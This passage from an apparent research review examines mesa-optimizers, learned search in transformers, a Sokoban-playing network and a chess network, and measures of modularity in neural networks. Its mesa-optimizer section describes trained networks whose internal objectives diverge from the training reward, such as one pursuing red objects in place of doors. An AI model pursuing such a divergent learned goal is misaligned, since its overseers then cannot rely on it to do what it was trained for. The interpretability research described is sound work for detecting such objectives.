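The experiment also differs from the method that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, because Xu and Rivera trained their classifier on activations, not raw weights. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every token in a text, and others from only one randomly chosen token. The classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart and could still do so for copies trained on a different set of problems. It placed copies that had learned from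 ten tokens between the two kinds. Xu and Rivera use learning from few tokens as a stand-in for having a sparse reward, and hence for being goal-directed. This is a large assumption, since all the copies were learning to predict the same kind of text, and the classifier may only have detected how much of it they had learned from.

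## Mesa-optimizers and internal search

The definition of a mesa-optimizer depends on how a system produces its behaviour, which behavioural tests ignore. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that training has produced. Training is itself an optimizer, because it searches through possible weights for ones with low error. Hubinger described the definition as "very mechanistic" on the podcast AXRP (2021), after mentioning Dennett's intentional stance as an alternative.

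The practical worry is that the two optimizers could have different objectives. Suppose a network gets a reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. Training might produce a network that searches for routes to doors, or one that searches for routes to red things. Both would do equally well in those mazes, but in a maze with blue doors and red chairs, the second would search for routes to the chairs.

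### What the definition includes

A car's route planner meets the definition. The options are the many routes it generates between two towns, the objective is a formula for how long each route takes, and the search is generating and comparing the routes. If someone replaces the formula with one for tolls, the same search will find cheap routes instead of fast ones.

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching through possible ways to do so; its designer did the searching. The cap's behaviour still perfectly fits an objective, namely behaving like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues note that such an objective is neither interesting nor useful. The same kind of objective gives any predictable component a top score on MEG.

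A lookup table is a harder case. A program can play noughts and crosses by trying every continuation and picking the move with the best result it can force. The game has fewer than 6,000 reachable positions, so one could run the program on all of them and store its moves in a table. The table would play exactly like the program, so it would get the same score on any behavioural test. But the table retrieves a move without comparing it with any others, so it isn't an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model that learns the correct output separately for each input will never be a mesa-optimizer.

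This distinction matters when the rules change. If three in a row now loses the game, the program needs one change to its objective, while the table needs many new entries.

Bundles of heuristics are the most difficult case. A chess player could follow rules like "capture undefended pieces" and "castle early" without working out where a move leads. Hubinger and colleagues thought that many networks of the time worked like this, and did not count such networks as optimizers. Read literally, though, the definition doesn't clearly exclude them. A chess network typically scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, which closely resembles searching a set of options for the best.

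An image classifier does the same with labels, yet Hubinger and colleagues say classifiers do not generally perform optimization. They must mean something stronger by "search", presumably that the system works out what each option would lead to and scores it on that basis. They acknowledge that optimizers have no general, precise definition.

They also give an argument for expecting search in networks that face very varied tasks. Training can put its effort into tuning heuristics, but it has to spread that effort over all N kinds of situation. Or it can build a search procedure that works in every one of them. Let P be the total effort of training, x the amount of optimization that the network does for itself each time it runs, and f(x) the cost of building a network that can do this. Each situation then gets a total of

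(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 50x, so x can be at most 20. With 10 kinds of situation, pure heuristics give 1,000/10 = 100 per situation, and pure search gives only 20. With 1,000 kinds, heuristics give 1 and search still gives 20. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it suggests that networks trained on puzzles with a huge number of layouts are a good place to look for mesa-optimizers.

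### Gradient descent inside a transformer

The first widely discussed candidate for a mesa-optimizer came from research on in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its input while its weights stay frozen. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that models do this by running a small training process of their own. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts weights in the direction that most reduces the error. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, would be doing something similar to a temporary model held in its activations.

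Von Oswald and colleagues studied this in very small transformers and a very simple task. The input consists of N pairs (x, y), where y is a fixed linear function of x that differs from task to task, plus one new x whose y the transformer has to predict. A linear model predicts Wx, and its squared error on the examples is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent, starting from W = 0 with step size η, gives W = (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ. The prediction for the new x is then

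(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention layer can compute exactly this if it omits softmax, a non-linear operation that real transformers use. The layer computes the product xᵢ · x for each example, then adds up the examples' y values weighted by these products. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new x is 3, and η is 0.4. Gradient descent gives W = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the prediction is 6. The attention layer multiplies 3 by 1 and by 2 to get weights of 3 and 6, then computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6.

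A transformer can in principle take a gradient step. More surprisingly, training produced this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single simplified attention layer on random tasks with ten examples each, and compared it with a layer whose weights they set by hand. The two were nearly indistinguishable on 10,000 new tasks. Averaging their weights, after correcting for scale, gave a layer with the same error. When the inputs were larger than any in training, both layers got worse in the same way.

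Deeper models fit the theory less well. Transformers with two or five layers did better than two or five steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant, GD++, that also transforms the inputs at each step, but the five-layer match required ten additional adjustable numbers. The blog post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* objects that this gives the theory a lot of freedom to fit whatever the network does. It also points out that one gradient step on a linear model is a linear operation, so a linear layer's ability to express it is less remarkable than it sounds. With softmax restored, the match was close but imperfect.

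### Why critics deny that this is agency

The researcher davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice", which started an argument in the comments on *Paper*, a forum post summarising the work. The commenter nostalgebraist replied that the transformer has no explicitly represented objective. The route planner can be switched from minimising travel time to minimising tolls, but no part of the transformer takes the gradient of a function that could be swapped for another. The formula for squared error is built into the weights. nostalgebraist argued that if this counts as optimizing an objective, so does running any program.

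I should be possible to test this objection by asking how easily one could redirect the layer, but there is no obvious threshold.

Another commenter on *Paper* asked whether a circuit would qualify if changing one internal number made it minimise a different kind of error, and how much the circuit could change before it became a new one.

Another objection in the same discussion was that the layer's objective doesn't concern consequences in the world, so most of the reasons for worrying about optimizers don't apply to it. The reply was that requiring such an objective would disqualify ordinary gradient descent, which everyone agrees is an optimizer. The reply is correct about the definition, but it also shows that an optimizer need not resemble an agent. The layer's predictions don't affect its later inputs, so it has no way to pursue a goal, and a single gradient step doesn't compare alternatives.

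### What later work found about in-context learning

Later studies confirmed parts of the theory for simple tasks and gave reasons to doubt it for real language models. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to next-token prediction, proposing that a transformer builds a temporary model of the sequence it is reading and improves that model by gradient steps as more tokens arrive. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a trained transformer performs one such step if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does not perform plain gradient descent on this problem.

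Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, studied Meta's LLaMa-7B. Plain gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. When they put eight examples into the prompt in ten different orders, the model's output changed with the order. They also calculated that the hand-built solution would need over 99.99% of the weights in some of the model's matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but it doesn't rule out every learning algorithm that resembles gradient descent. Shen and colleagues describe the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis.

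Language models may not usually need to learn anything from the examples in their prompts. A model given "What is the capital of France? Paris" a few times before a question about Germany has already learned in training that Berlin is the capital. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* argues that the examples mainly indicate which task to do. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) found overwhelming evidence that transformers can solve simple supervised tasks by mesa-optimization, but very little research on more complex tasks.

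*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gets closer to agency because it trains transformers on tasks in which their actions affect what they observe next. The training uses only rewards, not examples of correct actions, and the results are compared with several known strategies. One strategy plans all the way to the final outcome. Another looks only one step ahead, at how much the next observation is worth. The experiment varied γ, a number that controls how far training extends credit to later rewards. As γ rose, the transformers switched from acting like the one-step strategy to acting like the full planner, and the change was complete between 0.90 and 0.95. This shows that the training objective influences how far-sighted a transformer's behaviour is. But a lookup table copied from the full planner would behave the same way, so evidence of internal search has to come from inside the network.

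### A network that plans in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by trial and error, without giving it a planning algorithm or a model of the game. The network solved more levels when they showed it the starting position several times before its first move, as though it was using the extra time to plan.

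Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network and found that it sometimes walks in circles before it touches a box. According to *Pacing outside the box*, a post about the same work, 75% of the circles in the first five steps disappear if the network gets extra time at the start. The circles therefore seem to give the network more time to compute. A commenter on the post asked whether the network uses this time to search or just to analyse the current position more thoroughly.

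*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) answered much of this question by examining the network's components. The network has about 1.28 million weights and three main layers that run three times for each move. Its activations carry over from one move to the next, so it can keep working on a plan. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the level.

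Taufeeque and colleagues call 59 of the 96 channels path channels. Twenty of them record where boxes will go, ten record where the player will go, and 29 combine several directions. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. A plan is therefore a series of squares, each marked with a direction. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves up to about fifty steps ahead. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

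The network builds these trails in stages:

1. It places the first arrows near the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Small sets of weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, lengthen each trail by one square at a time. Trails grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some kernels continue in a straight line and others add a turn.
3. When a trail runs into a wall, the wall produces negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along the trail and erase it.
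4. Where a box could go in more than one direction, each direction's channel strengthens itself and weakens the others until only one remains. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.
5. Other channels copy the resulting plan into moves for the player and pick out the next one.

A simplified calculation with made-up numbers shows how the fourth stage works. Suppose "right" starts at 0.6 and "down" at 0.5, and in each round a direction gains half its own value and loses 0.8 times the other's. After one round, "right" is at 0.5 and "down" is at 0.27. After two rounds, "right" is at about 0.53 and "down" is close to zero. A small initial advantage is therefore enough for one direction to suppress the other. In a level with two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the two directions' channels to zero, and both paths stayed active.

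The third stage is the best evidence that this is search. In one level, a trail continued upwards from a junction, turned right at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative numbers spread back to the junction and weakened the upward path. The alternative path then grew and connected the box with its target. When the experimenters forced the negative numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad trail, a plan that pushed the box through the wall. In cases from 512 levels, this intervention prevented the retreat 85.1% of the time when applied to the long-term channels, but only 48.9% of the time when applied to the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other functions.

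### Ablations, interventions and replication

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the path channels matter by ablating the memory in different groups of channels. They replaced a group's activations with those the network would have computed from the previous position alone. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6% when done to all 59 path channels and by 10.5% when done to the other 37 channels.

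The first group is larger, so this comparison is a little unfair. With a random 37 of the path channels, the reduction was still 41.3%, about four times the 10.5% for the 37 others. The plan is clearly mostly in the path channels. But the others also had some effect, and Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the remaining channels.

They also edited channels to make the player take a different move from the one the network had chosen. If the labels are right, editing the arrows should change the move predictably.

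| Channels edited | How often the player made the intended move |
| --- | --- |
| Next move, copied across the grid | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths only | 86.3% |
| Player paths only | 53.2% |

The figure for player paths is low partly because the test included moves where the player was pushing a box, and these channels matter only when it isn't. Editing the network with probes from the earlier study worked less well, with 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. Those probes included channels that merely correlate with the plan as well as channels that contain it.

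Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights to check whether the original had learned an unusual solution by luck. Using an automatic method, they found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four had kernels for extending plans, and most of the networks showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. In the original network, this pattern appeared after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. So the solution is quite stable for this architecture and this game, though Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other architectures might learn something different.

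The mechanism also works outside the training conditions, as one would expect from search. The network trained only on 10 × 10 grids, but it can solve some much larger levels. On very large levels, the trails fade before they connect. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 strengthened the trails enough to solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 × 25, whereas the original network failed above 15 × 15. These results would be hard to explain if the network had just memorised good moves.

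### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They accept that in-context regression is a kind of mesa-optimization, but say it is not agentic. The Sokoban network acts in an environment, evaluates alternative paths, and drops those that fail, so there is a strong case that it meets the first two elements of the definition, a search and a space of options.

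The objective is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the numbers in the path channels also serve as values. Targets produce positive numbers, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network selects the path with the higher numbers. In a conference presentation, they describe this more cautiously as "sort of a value function". The same numbers are both the plan and its evaluation, and the network has no separate formula for scoring a finished plan. Unlike in the route planner, then, one cannot replace the evaluation and keep the search.

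They also claim that these values differ from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step and so favours short solutions. The path channels do not represent the length of a path. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two unfinished paths from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. They conclude that the network values a path close to completion.

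This is an interesting result, but I would be wary of the word "values".

The experimenters had to insert the unfinished paths. When the network starts from scratch, shorter paths usually connect first, because every path grows at about the same speed. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, finds shortest paths in a similar way, by exploring outwards in all directions and stopping when it first reaches the goal. It doesn't calculate a penalty for length, but people use it because they want short paths. One could equally well describe the Sokoban network as having an objective that includes short paths and a search that finds them imperfectly.

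The experiment doesn't show which of these descriptions is correct. If the network could detect that its plan was longer than necessary, whether it then corrected the plan would distinguish between the descriptions. The better-supported claim is that the network's method of choosing a path can conflict with the reward under artificial conditions. Taufeeque and colleagues call this difference benign.

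### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. The network also plays well without that search, so it may have learned to look ahead by itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports three findings from puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. Activations on the square where a piece will land two turns later have an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move now. Some attention heads carry information from later moves back to earlier ones. A simple probe can read the best move two turns ahead from the activations with 92% accuracy.

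The first two findings indicate that the network also uses this information. But the puzzles were a favourable sample, because the researchers had selected positions where look-ahead seemed especially likely.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. The paper also found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves instead of just one, which makes its computation look more like search.

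*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. It repeats the earlier analyses on these puzzles to see whether look-ahead has failed or something else has overridden it. It concludes that look-ahead still works, but the network's learned preferences about which moves are usually good override it.

The case for calling Leela a mesa-optimizer is weaker than the case for the Sokoban network. Representing future moves is part of searching, but the definition also requires the network to score alternatives by some objective, and these studies do not identify one. *Pacing outside the box* also notes that Leela does not clearly plan in repeated steps and that its algorithm is probably much more complicated.

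### Containing a planner and being one

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole trained network that implements some process of optimization. They warn against confusing this with an agent that has emerged inside the network, so finding a mesa-optimizer is not the same as finding a subagent. If Taufeeque and colleagues are right, their network is one optimizer with one objective, but it may or may not have agents as parts.

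About 0.8 million of the Sokoban network's 1.28 million weights belong to its final stage, which turns the finished plan into a move. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage with a probe of 135 numbers, and the probe predicted the next action with 77.9% accuracy. This suggests that the network contains a separable planner that takes up well under half of the weights, and that the remaining weights mostly turn its plans into moves.

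Dividing the planner itself into subagents is much harder. The channels for different directions compete, but each holds only part of a plan and has no aim of its own. When the part in a "box down" channel reaches a dead end, the kernels erase it. The three layers could also be subagents, since each has its own copy of the plan and its own values. But they exchange activations several times per move and work towards the same targets, so they are more naturally seen as stages of one search.

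The network also plans for each box separately, but it makes all the plans with the same weights, which it applies to every square of the grid. The number of plans depends on the number of boxes in the level, while the network stays the same. The plans are therefore more like several outputs of one planner than separate subagents.

The planner might not be an agent by other definitions. It makes a new plan when the walls are in a different place, because it can see them. But its weights are frozen, so it would probably fail Kenton and colleagues' counterfactual test if someone reversed the effect of the player's controls. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. A system could pursue a goal reliably through heuristics, and a system that searches could have an objective as narrow as squared error.

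Leela is a more promising example of a network with distinct parts that can conflict. Its look-ahead sometimes finds the right move, but habits that favour another move override it. Ablating the heads involved in look-ahead could show how separable the two are. But only the look-ahead resembles planning, since the habits are just a collection of preferences about moves, and both developed under the same pressure to play good chess. Someone who saw only Leela's moves on these puzzles would wrongly conclude that the network had failed to look ahead.

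## Modularity and separable parts

Leela's look-ahead and its habits count as separate parts only if someone could remove one and leave the other working. Researchers discuss this as modularity, a word they use for two properties. A network has structural modularity if its units form groups with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. It has functional modularity if removing one part harms one ability and spares the others. Researchers can calculate structural modularity from the weights alone, but they need experiments to test for functional modularity.

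The strictest of these experiments, the double dissociation, comes from neuroscience. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) explains that damage to one region must impair one function and spare another, while damage to a second region must do the reverse. The second result is important because one function may be more fragile than the other, and almost any damage would then seem to target it.

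### Two measures of structure

Both standard measures treat the network as a graph. The units are the nodes, and the strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight. The normalized cut of a division into groups X₁ to X_k is

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the connection strengths at each of the group's units, so a connection inside the group counts twice. Each term is the share of a group's connection strength that leads out of it. The n-cut is 0 if no connections run between groups and k if the groups have no internal connections.

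Newman's Q, which takes its name from the physicist Mark Newman, compares the division with chance:

Q = (1/2m) Σ ( Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m ) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of unit i's connections, and m is the total strength of all connections in the graph. The δ term is 1 if the two units are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the strength expected between the two units if connections were random, so a Q of 0 means that the groups are no more tightly connected than they would be by chance.

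For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. On the left side, a connection of strength 4 links the input to the hidden unit, and another links the hidden unit to the output. The right side is the same, and four connections of strength 1 cross between the sides. The connections within each side have a total strength of 8, and those leaving it have a total strength of 4, so each side's volume is 2 × 8 + 4 = 20. The n-cut is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4. The total strength m of all connections in the network is 20, so Q is 2 × (8/20 − (20/40)²) = 0.3.

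| Division | n-cut | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left side and right side | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Each hidden unit grouped with the opposite side's input and output | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| Three layers | 3 | −0.375 |

Grouping units by layer gives the worst possible n-cut for three groups because units in the same layer have no connections to each other. A structural module in an ordinary network therefore has to include units from several layers.

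### The clusterability experiments

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) applied the n-cut to small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 units. Training ended with pruning, which set 90% of the weights to zero. An algorithm then looked for the division of the neurons into four groups with the lowest n-cut.

A low n-cut can arise just because a few weights are much larger than the rest. As a control, the weights within each layer were shuffled 320 times, which kept their values but destroyed their arrangement, and each shuffled network was divided in the same way. The experiment covered small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). It also included networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

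| Dataset | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

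Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less modular than all of their shuffled versions. These networks classified only about 42% of new images correctly, so they may not have learned much that could be organised into modules.

Even the successful results show only modest modularity. An n-cut of 1.88 over four groups means that, on average, 47% of the connection strength at a group's units leads out of the group, compared with about 60% in untrained networks. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

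It is also unclear whether these groups do anything distinct. In another experiment, networks were trained to memorise arbitrary labels for 3,000 images of random noise, which has no natural subtasks for modules to specialise in. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for networks trained on images of clothes. Clusterability seems to come with learning of any kind, so it is weak evidence that a network has divided its work meaningfully.

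*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) superseded the earlier paper with broader experiments. Filan and colleagues tested six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found them reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions of themselves. Medium-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10 were usually not more clusterable than their shuffled versions unless training combined dropout with pruning.

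In their most informative experiment, Filan and colleagues tried to encourage modules through the choice of task. Each image consisted of two narrow digits side by side. In one version, the digits always matched and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits were independent and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it would help to process each half separately. Networks trained on the sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, as the researchers had predicted, but their absolute n-cuts were no lower.

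### Functions that share neurons

All these measurements assign each neuron to exactly one group. This is a serious limitation because two functions in a network can be completely separate even when both use every neuron.

Suppose a network has to pass two numbers, a and b, from its inputs to its outputs. It can give each number its own hidden neuron, in which case the graph is two disconnected chains with an n-cut of 0. Or the first hidden neuron can hold a + b and the second a − b. The output layer then recovers a as half the sum of the two neurons' values and b as half their difference. The network computes the same function, but now every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and no division of the six units into two groups has an n-cut below 1.

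Ablating neurons fails to separate a from b here too. If a = 3 and b = 1, the neurons hold 4 and 2. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the outputs to 1 and −1, so both are wrong. An experimenter can instead remove a direction by subtracting the neurons' average, 3, from each. The neurons then hold 1 and −1, and the outputs are a = 0 and b = 1. This removes a without changing b, so the network is functionally modular.

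Saha and colleagues looked for this situation in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. Recurrent networks carry activations from one time step to the next. The researchers compared two tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They divided the activations in increasingly flexible ways: by neuron, by subspace after a rotation, and by subspace after any invertible linear transformation that does not stretch the space too much. A subspace is a set of directions, like a flat sheet within ordinary space. They then ablated each part and scored how clean the double dissociation was.

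The result depended on the function that each neuron applies to its input. With the softplus function, 74% of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, and dividing the network by neuron scored 0.59. With tanh, only 30% specialised, and dividing by neuron scored 0.00. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised this only to 0.08, but a rotation raised it to 0.37 and a general linear transformation to 0.47. The tanh networks had separable parts, which earlier analyses of single neurons had missed.

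This is good evidence that mixed neurons do not rule out modules, but it has two limitations for anyone looking for subagents. Researchers must specify the two functions in advance, because the method trains each subspace to be sufficient for a named task, so it could not discover a goal that nobody had thought of. The evidence is also weaker for pretrained models. Saha and colleagues report that content separates from style in vision models and grammar from meaning in language models, but they tested this mainly by checking which inputs lie close together in each subspace. Two kinds of information can occupy different directions even if the model does not use them independently.

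Rotating the axes also fails to separate features when a network represents more features than it has neurons. For example, three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. If they are evenly spaced at 120°, deleting one also removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the others.

### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition avoids the limit by dividing the weights into parts, which can far outnumber the neurons. Each part of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix that reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, with a strength that depends on how much of the read direction is present.

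A small matrix shows the idea. Take

W = [3 1; 1 3]

where the semicolon separates the rows. It is the sum of [2 2; 2 2], which reads what the two inputs have in common, and [1 −1; −1 1], which reads how they differ. It is also the sum of its two rows, [3 1; 0 0] and [0 0; 1 3]. Both are valid divisions into rank-one pieces, and nothing in W favours either. But suppose that the inputs in practice are always either (1, 1) or (1, −1). For (1, 1), the output is (4, 4), and the common piece produces all of it. For (1, −1), the output is (2, −2), and the difference piece produces all of it. The rows are both needed every time. A method that prefers to use few pieces per input will therefore choose the common and difference pieces.

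The first version of the method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, made each component a complete set of weights, as large as the network itself, so 10,000 components of a 67-million-weight model would contain 670 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the components smaller by using rank-one pieces of individual matrices. The researchers tested both methods mainly on toy models where they already knew the right answer, and the methods could recover it. Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a whole language model, though a small one.

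This version trains a second network to predict how important each piece is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training tests whether the model still works when any combination of the unimportant pieces is removed. It does this by removing pieces at random, wholly or partly, and by searching for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

Without removal tests, the method could produce a separate piece for every text in the training data, each of which gives the right output for that text and is treated as unimportant for all others. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the pieces would amount to a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. The removal tests rule out such pieces because switching on several of them at once would ruin the output.

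#### What the pieces do, and how big they are

Each piece of an attention matrix in this model consists of two lists of 768 numbers, or 1,536 numbers. The largest pieces are in the other kind of layer and have 3,840 numbers. The roughly 205 pieces in use at any position therefore contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, under 3% of the 28 million weights outside the model's vocabulary tables.

Most pieces have narrow functions. One responds to the word "it", and another to "and", "or" and "but". A few are active nearly all the time. One pair of pieces is mostly responsible for attention to recent words in one layer, across several attention heads. Ablating one member of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent words, while ablating other pieces of the same matrix had little effect.

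Even simple behaviours need many pieces. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that are enough by themselves to give "her" a probability of 0.895. Four of them carry the information that the princess is female, and two respond to the verb. These six don't fully explain the prediction, however, because the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when the researchers partly restored the other pieces in the most damaging combination. An explanation that held up much better under this kind of test needed 150 pieces, many of which presumably suppress other predictions.

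The male version of the sentence needed 160 pieces, including 95 of the original 150 at the same positions. The two behaviours are therefore far from separate modules. If choosing one pronoun takes 150 pieces, most of which also serve other purposes, a subagent with its own goal would probably involve many more, and its boundary would be correspondingly harder to find.

#### How separable the pieces are

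The removal tests had mixed results. Bushnaq and colleagues used a search to choose which supposedly unimportant pieces to remove, then measured how far the output probabilities moved using KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160 steps, at which point the output bore almost no relation to the original. The model therefore needs some combinations of these "unimportant" pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues reasonably reply that perfect robustness may be too much to ask, since a long enough search can exploit random noise in unused parts of the network, and that the removals people would make in practice are the ones that matter.

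In one such practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the output of a single piece so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with limited effects on other text. A conventional method, training a small add-on, worked better and had fewer side effects when it used 947 examples. With only ten examples, the add-on affected unrelated text more than the edit did. The researchers say they picked this task because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons, so most behaviours would be harder to edit.

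The number of pieces is fairly stable. With between half and four times the original capacity, the method still used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces by a stricter count. The pieces themselves vary more. Across runs from different random starting points, the average similarity between a piece and its closest match was 0.28, where identical pieces score 1 and unrelated pieces score about 0.01. This is a form of the non-uniqueness that also affects circuits.

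#### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested Bushnaq and colleagues' method on larger models, with poor results. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, then gave a language model five texts and asked it to pick the odd one out. Four of the texts activated a given piece and the fifth activated a different piece, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With the pieces this method produced, the language model succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B. The method is sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might help, but its pieces had no recognisable theme in the Gemma and Qwen models.

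Cao and colleagues did much better with a method that ties each piece to a feature in the activations, scoring 68%, 62% and 57%. In Qwen-3-8B, removing chosen pieces affected the intended feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random ones.

They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and recovered much of a known mechanism for completing sentences like "Anna and Tom were cooking, and Tom handed the spoon to". To predict "Anna", the model has to detect that "Tom" appears twice and avoid repeating it. Some pieces detected the repeated name and passed this information to a later attention head. Deleting a single pair of pieces from that head largely removed its attention to the repeated name.

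Cao and colleagues dropped the training terms that encourage pieces to remain independent under ablation, because these terms had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Their pieces are easier to understand, but there is less reason to expect that one could safely remove any combination of the inactive ones.

### Training a network to have modules

Researchers can encourage a network to form modules during training instead of looking for them afterwards. Filan and colleagues added a training penalty that made a small digit classifier more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) takes a similar approach with a network that chooses actions, so its result is more relevant to subagents.

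Soligo and colleagues trained a network to move a player around a 4 × 4 grid and reach a goal while avoiding three balls that move at random. They gave every neuron a position in space and penalised each connection by its strength multiplied by its length. During training, neurons also swapped places whenever this reduced the total penalty. As a result, neurons that worked together ended up close to each other.

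As the penalty increased, the network split into two groups, one for left and right and one for up and down. Q rose by 340%, from a baseline of 0.12 to roughly 0.5. Average reward had dropped by 20.6% at the point where the split appeared in every training run. The split was incomplete, since the two groups still shared features in the first layer of weights.

They then disabled each group by overwriting its weights and biases.

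| | Left and right moves | Up and down moves | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 51% | 48% | 0.688 |
| Horizontal group disabled | 0% | 100% | 0.151 |
| Vertical group disabled | 100% | 0% | 0.176 |

This is a clean double dissociation. The remaining group also kept working properly, since the share of moves that ended in failure did not rise. The player still avoided the balls but could rarely reach a goal in another row or column.

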